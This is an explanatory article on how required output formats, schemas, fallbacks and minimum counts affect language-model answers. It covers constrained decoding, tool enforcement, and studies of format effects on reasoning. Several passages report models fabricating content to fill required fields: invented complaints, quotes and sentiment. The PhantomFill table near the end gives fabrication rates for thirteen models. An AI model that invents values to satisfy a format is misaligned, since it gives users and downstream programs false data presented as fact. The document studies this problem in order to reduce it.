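# How required output formats, fallbacks and minimum counts change what language models return

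## What an output-format instruction is and how it is enforced

An output-format instruction specifies the form a language model's answer must take, such as a JSON object with set fields, one label from a list, or at least three findings. Developers write these instructions mainly because another program will read the answer. A help-desk database, for example, can use a field named `sentiment` much more easily than a paragraph about how the customer seems to feel. An answer in a form that a program can read is called structured output, and an answer in ordinary prose, with no required format, is called free text.

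The usual notation is JSON, which puts named fields inside braces and lists (or "arrays") inside square brackets. A schema describes which fields an output must have and which values each field may take. Most developers write their schemas in JSON Schema, a language of keywords such as `type`, `required` and `enum`. For years people used JSON Schema only to check finished documents. According to a case study by the software vendor .txt on the JSON Schema website, toolmakers then began using the same schemas to control text while a model is generating it.

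### One ticket and its schema

Suppose a company runs its support tickets through a model, and this one comes in:

> Order 4417, delivered Tuesday. Please see the attached photo.

The company's software forwards only the text, so the model has no photo to go on. The developer has asked for this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "sentiment": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["negative", "neutral", "positive"]
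    },
    "complaints": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {"type": "string"},
      "minItems": 3
    },
    "customer_quote": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "The customer's own words about the problem"
    }
  },
  "required": ["sentiment", "complaints", "customer_quote"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Most of this is harmless bookkeeping. The pressure on the answer comes from a few places:

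- `required` makes all three fields compulsory, including a quote about a problem that the customer never described. (Required fields can lead a model to make something up.) An empty string would technically pass, since the schema sets no minimum length, but nothing tells the model that an empty string is welcome.
- `enum` is a closed list of values. "Neutral" looks like the safe choice here, but it is still a claim about the customer's mood, and a person who photographs a smashed lamp is probably not neutral.
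- `minItems` sets a minimum count of three complaints. The ticket states none.
- There is no fallback value, meaning an allowed value such as `null` or "insufficient evidence" that marks the answer as missing. With one in each of the two string fields, and with `minItems` at 0, the model could abstain on everything and still return valid JSON.

Schemas like this are ordinary. Google's *Structured outputs*, the documentation for its Gemini models, has an example with a required `sentiment` field and the same three labels, also without a fallback. The sample input is a customer praising a new interface, which fits one of the labels, so the example doesn't show what happens when none of them fits.

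### Three strengths of enforcement

The weakest way to enforce a schema is to put it in the prompt, because nothing checks the output. Valid output isn't guaranteed, and its likelihood depends on the model and the schema. For *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected 9,558 real schemas from public code and services, and prompted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, with an instruction and two examples. It returned valid output for 90% of the simple function-call schemas and for 13% of those with 100 to 500 fields. Newer models do much better. In *Good-Enough Structured Generation*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick ran the same collection on GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which got 86% and 91% right on the first attempt. The failures are format violations, such as a missing brace, an omitted field, or a sentence of prose where JSON should be. For the ticket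 above, "I can't tell from this text" would also be a format violation, even though it would be the most accurate response the model could give.

Validation with a retry is stronger. The developer's program runs a validator, which is ordinary code that parses the answer and compares the JSON with a schema. If the answer is invalid, the program either asks again from scratch or sends the validator's error message back to the model with the request. With up to five retries, Lee and colleagues brought GPT-5 nano to 94% by either method, and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 97% from scratch and 98% with error messages. The error messages helped most on the largest schemas. On those with more than 500 fields, GPT-5 nano reached 86.6% without them and 92.1% with them. This method guarantees that no invalid output gets through, but not that the program will get any output. It can also encourage padding. If the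 model correctly returns an empty list of complaints and the list fails validation, the error message asks for more items, and the model may pad the list.

Constrained decoding is the strongest. A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the surrounding software picks one. Constrained decoding intervenes between those two events:

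1. A parser tracks where in the schema the output has got to. (Outlines, an open-source tool, compiles the schema into a finite-state machine for this, as *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) explains.)
2. The parser works out which tokens could come next in a valid output. After `"sentiment": "`, only tokens that begin one of the three labels qualify.
3. The model computes its probabilities as usual.
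4. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero, rescales what remains so that it adds up to one, and picks. The loop repeats until the object is complete.

If the parser represents the schema faithfully and the output doesn't hit a length limit, the finished output will match the schema. Enforcement doesn't have to slow generation. Guidance, another open-source tool, skips ahead wherever the schema allows only one continuation. In Geng and colleagues' timings on function-call schemas, it took 6.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 15.4 for the unconstrained model and 30.3 for Outlines.

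None of these methods checks the answer against the ticket, so a validator accepts three invented complaints as readily as three real ones. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured form and content separately for 21 models that had to fill in a schema from a supplied text. GPT-5.4 produced schema-valid JSON 99.3% of the time but got 79.8% of the individual values right. Some of that gap comes from strict marking, since "United States" scores zero where the answer key has "American", and a correct list in the wrong order loses points. The benchmark also comes from a vendor that entered its own model. *STAGE* (2026) supports the same point with a cleaner comparison of the same model with and without constrained decoding. For Qwen3-4B, the constraint raised schema compliance from 92.1% to 95.2%, while the share of correct values fell from 69.1% to 66.9%.

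### What masking does to the probabilities

In symbols, the rule in step 4 is

$$p'(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ is valid}]}{\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[v \text{ is valid}]}$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the model's probability for token $x_t$ given the text so far, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a valid token and 0 for any other.

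In this example, the model has reached the `sentiment` field of the ticket. The numbers are invented, and each opening is treated as a single token.

| Opening | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| "there is no evidence" | 0.80 | 0 |
| "negative" | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| "neutral" | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| "positive" | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The three valid labels have a combined probability of 0.20, so the software divides each label's probability by 0.20. If it always takes the most likely token, the database records "negative", and the JSON doesn't show that four-fifths of the probability had been on abstaining. Logging the probabilities after the mask is applied doesn't help, because a reader would see 0.60 for "negative" and think the model leaned fairly clearly towards it.

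Real services may not rely on masking alone. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation states that the service adds a system prompt explaining the expected format. This prompt probably shifts the model towards the labels before any masking happens. The abstention is still lost, but some of it may be lost at the prompt.

Masking can also distort the odds among the valid outputs, because it decides one token at a time. Ideally, outputs would follow the model's own distribution over whole outputs, restricted to the valid ones and rescaled: $p(x \mid \text{valid}) \propto p(x) \cdot \mathbf{1}[x \text{ is valid}]$. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives the example of a model that gives every string of five binary digits equal probability, under a rule that a string starting with 0 may contain only 0s. Seventeen strings are valid (00000 and the sixteen that start with 1), so each should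 come up 1/17 of the time. Under masking, the first digit is 0 half the time, and every digit after that 0 is forced, so 00000 comes up 1/2 of the time and each of the others 1/32. The mask checks only whether an opening can still lead to a valid output, not how much probability the model gives to the valid endings. Calculating that probability means summing over every possible continuation, which *GrammarRL* (2026) notes is generally impractical. Park and colleagues proposed grammar-aligned decoding in 2024 to get closer to the target distribution. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes it as an approximation by adaptive sampling, and *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) says it matches the target distribution in the limit.

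Grammar-aligned decoding would not restore the abstention, though, because it also gives zero probability to everything outside the schema. If the model is equally likely to complete the output validly after each of the three sentiment labels, the labels keep the same probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

### How much of a schema the tools really enforce

The guarantee of constrained decoding holds only for the parts of JSON Schema that a tool implements, and tools vary a lot. Geng and colleagues tested six of them and kept three numbers apart. Declared coverage is the share of schemas that a tool accepts without an error. Empirical coverage is the share for which the output then turned out valid. The compliance rate is the second divided by the first, so it estimates how far one can trust a tool that has accepted a schema. These are the results for the schemas with 100 to 500 fields:

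| Tool | Declared | Empirical | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9% | 9% | 100% |
| Guidance | 60% | 41% | 69% |
| Llamacpp | 61% | 39% | 63% |
| XGrammar | 69% | 28% | 41% |
| Prompt only | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| Outlines | 47% | 3% | 6% |

(Gemini supported under 1% of this group and has no row. OpenAI's row used a different and stronger model, so its empirical figure isn't comparable with the rest. Outlines lost many cases to a 40-second time limit.)

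OpenAI rejected nine in ten schemas and produced valid output for all the others. XGrammar accepted far more schemas but let some errors through. On the official JSON Schema test suite, which covers 45 categories of feature, XGrammar failed to block some invalid output in 38 categories and Guidance in one. Developers get an error when a schema is rejected but not when it is only partly enforced, so the permissive failure is worse for them.

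These figures date from early 2025, and the tools have changed since. In *STAGE*, XGrammar compiled 798 of 851 test schemas; the other 53 used keywords it didn't support, such as `uniqueItems`. But XGrammar can still silently fail to enforce part of a schema it compiles. *DConstrain* (2026) tested XGrammar 0.2.8 on a deliberately hard set of 305 schemas that DConstrain's own compiler had rejected. XGrammar returned a grammar for 298, and for 124 of those, a search found a complete JSON text that the grammar accepted but the schema forbade.

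The hosted services show a similar split between easy and hard schemas. In *Good-Enough Structured Generation*, the built-in structured-output mode covered 50.2% of the whole collection for GPT-5 nano and 77.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, well short of the retry loop. Part of the reason is that the grammars behind constrained decoding can't express everything in JSON Schema, such as rules that make one field depend on another. But these figures weight every schema equally, and most everyday schemas are probably closer to the function-call group, where GPT-5 nano's built-in mode reached 97.0% and the loop 98.8%. The loop was also slower for GPT-5 nano, at about 3.6 seconds against 1.7. Choosing between the built-in mode and the loop hardly affects validity for a schema as small as the ticket one, but for a large schema it makes sense to run a separate validator even when the decoder is supposed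 to have enforced it.

### What the main providers offer

OpenAI introduced strict schemas in August 2024. *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reported that a new GPT-4o model scored 100% on the company's own schema-following tests, while an older GPT-4 scored under 40%. The gain came from constrained decoding and extra training on complicated schemas. All three big providers now offer some version of strict schemas, but they would treat the ticket schema differently.

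OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* documentation, as of August 2026, lists `minItems` among the supported keywords, so the schema should run as written and the decoder should make the model return at least three complaints. The schema must mark every field as required, so a developer who wants an optional field gives it a type that includes `null`, which also creates a fallback value. OpenAI still offers an older JSON mode, which ensures only that the output parses, whatever fields it contains.

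As of October 2026, Anthropic's service accepts only 0 and 1 as values for `minItems` and returns an error if a request sets it to 3. Most of Anthropic's client libraries avoid the error by moving the unsupported constraint from the schema into the field's description. The minimum of three then becomes an instruction in the prompt instead of a rule enforced by constrained decoding, though some of these libraries also check the response against the original schema.

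Anthropic also limits each request to 24 optional fields and 16 fields with a union type (such as text or `null`), because both make the compiled grammar much larger, and it advises developers to make fields required where they can. This keeps the grammar smaller, but it can remove the places where a model might abstain. Adding "insufficient evidence" to a closed list of text values gives the model a way to abstain without counting toward either limit.

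Google's Gemini service supports `enum`, `null`, `required` and `minItems`, so it too should accept the ticket schema unchanged. But Vertex AI, a different Google product, ignores schema fields it doesn't support and still handles the request, according to Google Cloud's *Structured output* page.

The guarantees have documented exceptions. An output that hits the length limit may stop partway through the object. Anthropic's models may return a label with different capitalization from the one in the list. Both OpenAI and Anthropic let a safety refusal override the schema and flag it separately, but neither describes this as a way to report missing information, so a developer shouldn't rely on it for the ticket with no photo. OpenAI warns that a model may hallucinate because it tries to fit the schema even when the input is unrelated, and suggests using the prompt to tell the model to return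 empty values in that case. Google tells developers to check the values in their own code, since an output can satisfy the schema and still be wrong.

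## Deciding how much format to impose while the model reasons

Since 2024, researchers have debated whether a required format makes wrong answers more likely, mainly on multi-step tasks such as arithmetic and logic puzzles. Models do better on these tasks when they write out their working before the answer (chain-of-thought reasoning). A required format can shorten that working, move it after the answer or leave no room for it.

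### The dispute over *Let Me Speak Freely?*

The argument began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models on three reasoning tasks: solving school maths problems (GSM8K), joining the last letters of a few words (Last Letter), and tracking who holds which object after a series of swaps (Shuffled Objects). The models answered in free text, in a format described in the prompt, or in JSON mode. The team averaged scores over nine wordings of each prompt because small changes in wording can change scores a lot.

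On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% in free text, 74.7% when told only to reply in JSON, and 49.3% when the prompt also gave a schema. Under the same conditions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 75.1%, 64.7% and 48.9%. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4% with the schema, but 60% of its JSON answers on that task didn't parse, so much of the drop probably came from format violations rather than bad arithmetic. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score barely dropped. On classification tasks, however, JSON mode did about as well as free text and sometimes better.

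The best-known reply came from .txt, whose business is structured generation. Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, objected that the prompts weren't comparable. In one Last Letter test, the JSON prompt for Llama contained the instruction "You must use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or giving a schema. He also objected to how Tam and colleagues had used Claude 3 Haiku to extract the final answer from each response. On one set of recorded free-text answers, changing the parser raised the score from 35% with a strict text pattern to 57% with Claude and 61% with Kurt's own looser patterns. When Kurt reran the tasks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with better prompts, constrained decoding scored slightly higher on all three: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on Last Letter, and 44% against 41% on Shuffled Objects.

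In that rerun, Kurt's "unstructured" prompt for GSM8K and Last Letter also asked for JSON and showed JSON examples. On those two tasks, the rerun compared enforced JSON with unenforced JSON, so it couldn't detect any harm from asking for JSON.

Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, noticed this, wrote a proper free-text prompt, and ran the tests again. Kurt's result held for Llama, which did better with constrained decoding on Last Letter and scored within about a point of its free-text results on the other two tasks, but it didn't hold for GPT-4o-mini. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored about the same with or without a required format on GSM8K and Last Letter, but on Shuffled Objects it got 95.1% in free text, 89.8% with constrained decoding, 81.7% in JSON mode and 79.7% through function calling. Adding examples to the prompt widened the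 gap. Poor prompts had exaggerated the original losses, but better prompts didn't remove them in every case.

### Why the answer field should come last

Tam and colleagues did find one clear cause. On Last Letter, every GPT-3.5 Turbo response in JSON mode put the answer before the reason. For the words "Ada Boris Chen", the two orders look like this:

```json
{"answer": "asn", "reason": "Ada ends in a, Boris in s, Chen in n."}
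{"reason": "Ada ends in a, Boris in s, Chen in n.", "answer": "asn"}
```

A program reads these as the same object, but the order matters to the model because it generates text from left to right and each token can draw only on the tokens before it. In the first object, the model has to produce "asn" with no working, and the `reason` field is only a justification, because the model can't go back and change the answer if the explanation comes out differently. In the second, the model has already written the three letters when it gives the answer.

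A schema with no reasoning field has the same problem. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) gave models 100 hard competition maths problems and asked for a JSON object containing only an answer. GPT-4o's score fell from 56.3% to 17.0%. With a `reasoning` field before the answer, it scored 58.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 scored no lower with only the answer field, but nothing enforced the format, so they may have written out their working anyway.

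A model with a thinking mode reasons in a hidden scratchpad before it writes the visible answer, so field order should matter less. Putting the reasoning first is still the safer default because it has no downside.

### Whether the prompt or the decoder causes the loss

A format can do harm in the prompt, where the request for JSON changes what the model is likely to write, and in the decoder, which enforces the schema. In *The Format Tax* (April 2026), Lee and colleagues separated the two effects by running the same prompts with and without constrained decoding.

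The tests covered ten models, six with open weights (3 to 32 billion parameters) and four available only through an API. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, and the tasks were competition maths (MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and open-ended writing. The reasoning tasks used a simple layout with the reasoning before the answer. A correct answer counted even if the format was broken, so format errors didn't add to the measured loss of accuracy.

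On the open-weight models, the three reasoning tasks gave 144 comparisons between formatted output and free text. With formatted output, accuracy was significantly lower in 72 and significantly higher in 4. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results at the threshold used. Losses were most common in maths (40 of 48 comparisons) and logic (26 of 48). Science had only 6 of 48, but that test had only 198 questions, so it was less able to detect a small loss. Averaged over tasks and formats, without constrained decoding, Qwen3-32B lost 5.8 percentage points of accuracy and OLMo 3.1 32B lost 0.9.

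These results are also relevant to Kurt's complaint about parsers. A rule-based scorer put the average loss in maths at 10.1 points, but it missed correct answers in unfamiliar markup. When a language model judged the answers instead, the measured loss fell to 6.6 points, so about a third of the apparent loss came from the scoring.

Most of the harm that remained came from the prompt. Lee and colleagues found a significant effect in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format. The effect appeared with the prompt alone in 36 of those, and only under constrained decoding in the other 3. On average, the prompt lowered scores by 3.9 points and the decoder lowered them by another 1.6. Constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% in free text. A better decoder, such as a grammar-aligned one, could therefore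 recover only the smaller part of the loss.

The prompt seems to cause errors partly by changing how much the model writes. Structured answers were shorter than free-text ones 71% of the time, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Right answers turned wrong most often where the length had changed most, in either direction. This is a correlation, and the models gave only one answer per question, with fairly random sampling, so some of those answers would have changed anyway.

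The API models mostly did better. With a required format but no constrained decoding, GPT-5 nano, an older model, scored 5.2 points lower on average than in free text, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano scored 1.2 to 2.5 points higher. Constrained JSON didn't hurt these three much, but constrained XML lowered GPT-5.4 nano's maths score by 59 points. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues think its training for structured output probably covered JSON and didn't carry over to other grammars.

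No format was reliably the safest among the open models, and Tam and colleagues had found no consistently best format either. *Lost in Formatting* (2026) reports the same for fine-tuned models that extract information from text. In some of its cases, changing only the format shifted the F1 score (which combines missed items and false ones) by over 40%.

Format can also affect text that has no single right answer. Lee and colleagues found that writing in LaTeX scored lower even after they stripped out the markup and judged only the prose. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) used prompts such as "Name a tree" and found that models gave slightly more conventional answers in data formats than in prose. Average surprisal, which measures how unusual an answer is, fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. Only six of the 44 models showed a measurable shift when considered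 individually, so this matters mainly to people who brainstorm with one of the more inventive models.

### Letting the model reason first

If reasoning and formatting interfere with each other, they can be separated. In two-pass generation, the model first answers in free text, with no mention of a format, and a second call converts the answer. Tam and colleagues found that this scored nearly the same as free text for most models, though Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored slightly lower because of conversion errors.

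Lee and colleagues compared two passes with one on the six open models. Two passes significantly improved 42 of 72 comparisons, with an average gain of 6.8 points, and worsened 2. Thinking in a scratchpad before a single formatted answer improved 43, with an average gain of 9.2 points, but worsened 11. Eight of those 11 were on the logic puzzles. Thinking therefore helps about as often and by more, but it goes wrong more often. (It also doesn't stop padding, as the section on minimum counts explains.)

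Some of the two-pass gain may not be recovered reasoning. On the science questions, Qwen3-8B's two-pass answers averaged 7 points higher than its own free-text answers, but a faithful conversion shouldn't raise the score. Perhaps the second call completed answers that were incomplete or never chose a letter.

The conversion can also fail badly. When the prompt gave Qwen3-8B a LaTeX grammar and no examples, its puzzle score was 31.3 points below free text with one pass and 36.3 points below with two. Combining thinking with two passes isn't always better. OLMo 3.1 32B averaged 9 points below its own free text in maths when it used both.

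On writing tasks, GPT-5 nano's quality score fell by 4.8 points when it produced LaTeX in one pass and by 1.5 points when it used two. With thinking on, the one-pass loss grew to 7.9 points.

Other methods build the same separation into the decoder:

- CRANE, which Banerjee and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds rules to a strict grammar so that the model can write reasoning as well as the part that has to parse.
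- Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, let the model reason freely until a trigger switches constrained decoding on.
- Draft-conditioned constrained decoding, the method in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, starts with an unrestricted draft and then generates the structured answer with the draft in view.

A theoretical argument supports all of these. According to Lee and colleagues, Banerjee's team proved that a model held to a finite grammar, with no reasoning tokens, can solve only problems in TC⁰, roughly those that circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input. Every token a model writes gives it another round of computation, and a short fixed answer allows only a few rounds. The proof concerns what is possible in principle, so it doesn't predict how much a particular schema will lower a model's score.

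### Long schemas and short token limits

In June 2026 Fan argued that how much a required format hurts a model's performance depends on how much capacity the model has to spare. The main test compared three prompts on the 100 hard maths problems. The first was a short instruction to think step by step. The second was a 1,774-character JSON schema that required the model to restate the problem, list the known values, name possible pitfalls, check every step and so on. The third asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose.

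This prose control is the most useful part of the design. A long schema changes both the form of the answer and the amount of analysis in it, and a comparison with a one-line prompt can't tell these apart. The scores, in percent, were:

| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose | Long JSON schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

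Fan measured Haiku's apparent losses, 8 points to the extra analysis and 28 to JSON, with responses capped at 2,048 tokens. Haiku hit that cap on 49% of its JSON answers, and 45 of those 49 answers were wrong. Haiku is a wordy model. On problems that both it and Sonnet solved with the short prompt, it used a median of 665 tokens, compared with 94 for Sonnet. Haiku's JSON score rose to 81.7% with a cap of 4,096 tokens and to 84.0% with a cap of 8,192.

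That last figure is higher than the score for detailed prose. Fan gives no truncation rate for the prose control, which may also have hit the cap. So for Haiku, the experiment shows that a long schema needs a high cap, but it provides little evidence about whether JSON itself does any harm.

GPT-4o-mini is better evidence for Fan's view. None of its JSON answers hit the cap, and quadrupling the cap raised its score only from 34% to 36%, far below the prose control. Shortening the schema helped much more. The model scored 58.3% with a 117-character schema that had just a reasoning field and an answer field, 47.1% with a medium schema and 36.3% with the long one, compared with 59.0% in free text. The schemas differed in length, nesting and number of fields, so it isn't clear which of these lowers the score.

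The evidence that format doesn't affect Sonnet is weaker than it looks in the table. Sonnet scored 93% with the long schema in the earlier batch, but 60% and 63% when Fan later reran it. Its results with the short prompt and the shorter schemas held steady. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the API service. That may be right, but a format effect could also cause a drop that appears only with the long schema.

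Fan also tried delayed formatting, in which the model solves the problem in prose and then writes the JSON in the same response. Haiku's score rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% in free text, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 37.4% to 56.7%, compared with 59.6% in free text. The delayed version also used a much shorter schema, which probably accounts for some of the improvement. Haiku scored 90.3% with the two-field schema and no delay.

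The worst result came from a forced function call. In function calling, the developer describes a function and the model returns the arguments for it, usually as JSON. If the call is compulsory, the model may go straight to the arguments. GPT-4o-mini scored 10% this way, compared with 60% in free text and 51% in plain JSON mode. When the call was optional, it skipped the function on 92 of the 100 problems and scored 57%. When Fan let it reason in one turn and submit through the function in the next, it scored 59%. The function call seems harmless as long as the model can work the problem out first.

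The evidence for stronger models is thin. When Claude Opus 4.7 had to use JSON, its score dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 problems from the AIME maths competition, and by 4.0 points on GPQA. Neither drop was statistically significant, and the two together reached significance only in an analysis that Fan labels exploratory. With extended thinking on, the AIME score in JSON was 94.7%.

### Why the two papers disagree about Haiku 4.5

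Lee and colleagues found no loss in maths for Haiku 4.5, and Fan found a loss of 36 points. Their set-ups were quite different:

| | *The Format Tax* | *Capacity, Not Format* |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Two fields | Seven top-level fields, most with several parts |
| Token limit | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| Problems | 500, of mixed difficulty | 100, all from the hardest level |
| Free text | 91.8% | 88.7% |
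| Change with JSON | +1.1 points (+3.0 with constrained decoding) | −36.2 points |

Difficulty explains little of the loss, because Haiku did fine on Fan's hard problems with a two-field schema. Most of the loss came from combining the long schema with the low token limit. With the long schema and Lee and colleagues' limit of 8,192 tokens, the loss shrank to 4.7 points, which is not much on 100 problems. A developer who gives Haiku 4.5 a short schema and plenty of tokens should expect something like Lee and colleagues' result.

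### Studies that found no loss, and cases where structure helps

In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reported that format had no causal effect on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 scenarios. They ran eight datasets in free text, JSON, XML and YAML, using matching templates that each had a reasoning part and an answer part. They also varied the persona in the system prompt to separate the format's effect from that of the instructions.

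The 48 scenarios are 24 pairs of dataset and format, each counted at two significance thresholds. Format made a significant difference in two pairs at the 5% threshold and three at the 10% threshold, which is about what chance would produce. One of the three differences was an improvement.

"No effect" overstates the result. On one dataset of IT operations questions, GPT-4o scored 25% in free text and 33% in JSON, which counted as no effect because the difference wasn't significant. On several other datasets it scored above 90%, so the questions were probably too easy to reveal much. The finding still fits the other evidence. GPT-4o had a short format here that put reasoning first, and in Fan's tests it also lost nothing with the two-field schema. Yuan and colleagues found more effects in small models (7 of 24 scenarios), while OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, was consistently resilient.

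Structure can also raise accuracy. A closed list of labels rules out stray answers, which Tam and colleagues think is why JSON mode helped with classification. A required reasoning field can stop a model from guessing. When OLMo 3.1 32B answered the logic puzzles in free text, it guessed without reasoning on 16% of them, and the structured format prevented that. In Fan's tests on multiple-choice questions, a JSON schema with a field for analysing the options raised Haiku's score by 15 points in law and lowered it by 13 in physics. Going through the options one by one suits a legal question better than it suits a physics derivation.

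The effect of constrained decoding can also depend on how a model was trained. Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, tested 11 open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, including some base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. On a reading-comprehension test, constrained decoding raised the Llama 3 base model's score from 42.5% to 59.6% but lowered the instruction-tuned Phi-3's from 72.8% to 63.2%. The scoring probably favoured free text, because any answer containing the correct phrase counted as right, and longer answers are more likely to contain it.

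Requiring a format can lower scores even on multiple-choice tasks. Schall and de Melo describe classification as mostly stable, with Phi-3 as the exception on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But their results include another exception, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, which scored 54.4% without the format and 41.0% with it.

### Very small models and tool calls

Lee and colleagues' finding that the decoder does little harm may not extend to the smallest models. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with under 2 billion parameters, the kind a company might run on a phone. Constrained decoding with an answer-only schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but cut the share of right answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The models may have done some working when they were unconstrained. In arithmetic, 32.2% of the unconstrained answers were right, but only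 3.3% were both right and in a usable form.

The share of outputs that were both valid and correct hardly changed (12.0% before, 11.0% after), but the errors became harder to detect. Before, many wrong outputs were also invalid, so a validator would have caught them. Afterwards, 88.9% of all outputs were valid but wrong. One of the three models, SmolLM2-1.7B, gained accuracy because its unconstrained JSON was so poor.

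Ray's most striking result came from a task that required almost no reasoning, in which Qwen2.5-1.5B copied the details of a meeting into a calendar request. It got 91.5% right when the prompt alone specified JSON and 48.0% right under constrained decoding, with every output valid in both cases. All 104 failures under constrained decoding had the wrong duration, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. A general loss of ability wouldn't be so concentrated in one field, so this may be a quirk in how that model and decoder handled one number. The result supports checking values field by field, but it is weak evidence for predicting how much accuracy would drop in other settings.

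Constrained decoding can also stop a model from using its tools. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a production system in which several open-weight models stopped calling tools once a JSON schema was switched on, though tool calling and the schema each worked alone. A tool call starts with tokens that don't belong to the answer schema, so the mask blocks them. If the help-desk model could look up order 4417, the mask might prevent the lookup, and the model would have to fill in the fields without it. Running the tools first and applying the schema only to the final response restored the calls.

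### Choosing between one pass and two

**One pass with a plain schema** costs nothing extra and is enough when the task needs little working, such as labelling a ticket or copying out an order number. It is also a reasonable start when the model already gets over 90% right in free text, which is Fan's rule of thumb. That figure comes from a handful of models and mostly from maths, so it is only a rough guide.

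**One pass with the reasoning first** suits tasks with several steps, provided the model is fairly strong and the schema is short:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "reasoning": {"type": "string"},
    "answer": {"type": "number"}
  },
  "required": ["reasoning", "answer"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

A reasoning field uses extra output tokens, so the token limit needs to be well above the longest answer the developer expects, and the program should log every response that reaches it. Fields that no program or person will read are worth deleting, since they use tokens and may lower accuracy. It also helps to check some raw outputs to confirm that the reasoning comes first, especially in JSON mode, which doesn't control the order. If the model has a thinking mode, that can replace the reasoning field, but it uses more hidden tokens and is somewhat more likely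 to make the results worse.

**Two passes** make sense when a small or open-weight model has a hard problem, when the schema has to be long, when people will read the output as prose, or when the model must use tools before it answers. Lee and colleagues estimate that this takes roughly twice the tokens and adds the delay of a second call. The second prompt should tell the model to convert the first answer, not solve the problem again. Keeping the free-text answer lets you find conversion errors later.

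If the free text ends with a fixed line such as "ANSWER: 42", a few lines of ordinary code can do the second step, putting the number into JSON without another model call. Ray repackaged the unconstrained calendar outputs this way and kept the full 91.5%. This works for a number or a label, but not for a long schema whose values are scattered through several paragraphs.

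## Required fields when the answer is missing

The studies in the previous section used questions that had answers. But a required field may call for information that the input doesn't contain, as with the ticket whose photo never reached the model. The model can then break the format, write a disclaimer in the field, or make up a value.

### How PhantomFill works

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested how the format affects what a model does in that position. The main test used 40 invented social media posts on subjects such as health claims, parenting and finance. Each post came with engagement counts (12,400 likes and 870 replies, for example) but without the text of a single reply, and the model had to describe how people were reacting. It answered the same question in three formats:

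- free text of two to four sentences
- JSON with a fallback value in every field, which was `insufficient_evidence` for closed lists and `null` for text and arrays
- JSON with required fields only, including a closed list for sentiment, an array with a minimum count and a representative quote

The schema was only in the prompt, so a model could still answer in prose. Code checked whether the JSON fields held concrete values or fallbacks. A language model judged the free text, and a second judge from another model family agreed with it on 93% of answers. In a control version, Usman added three replies that all took the same side, which made concrete answers correct. This control would have revealed a model that abstained on everything.

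Usman counts any claim about what people think or feel as a fabrication. That's a little strict for sentiment, since 12,400 likes are some evidence that people liked the post. But the likes aren't evidence for themes or quotes from replies that weren't in the model's input.

### Results for the thirteen models

These are the percentages of answers that contained a fabrication. Each is based on 40 answers, except for Opus in the JSON formats, where each is based on 53.

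| Model | Free text | JSON with fallback | JSON, required only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
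| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |

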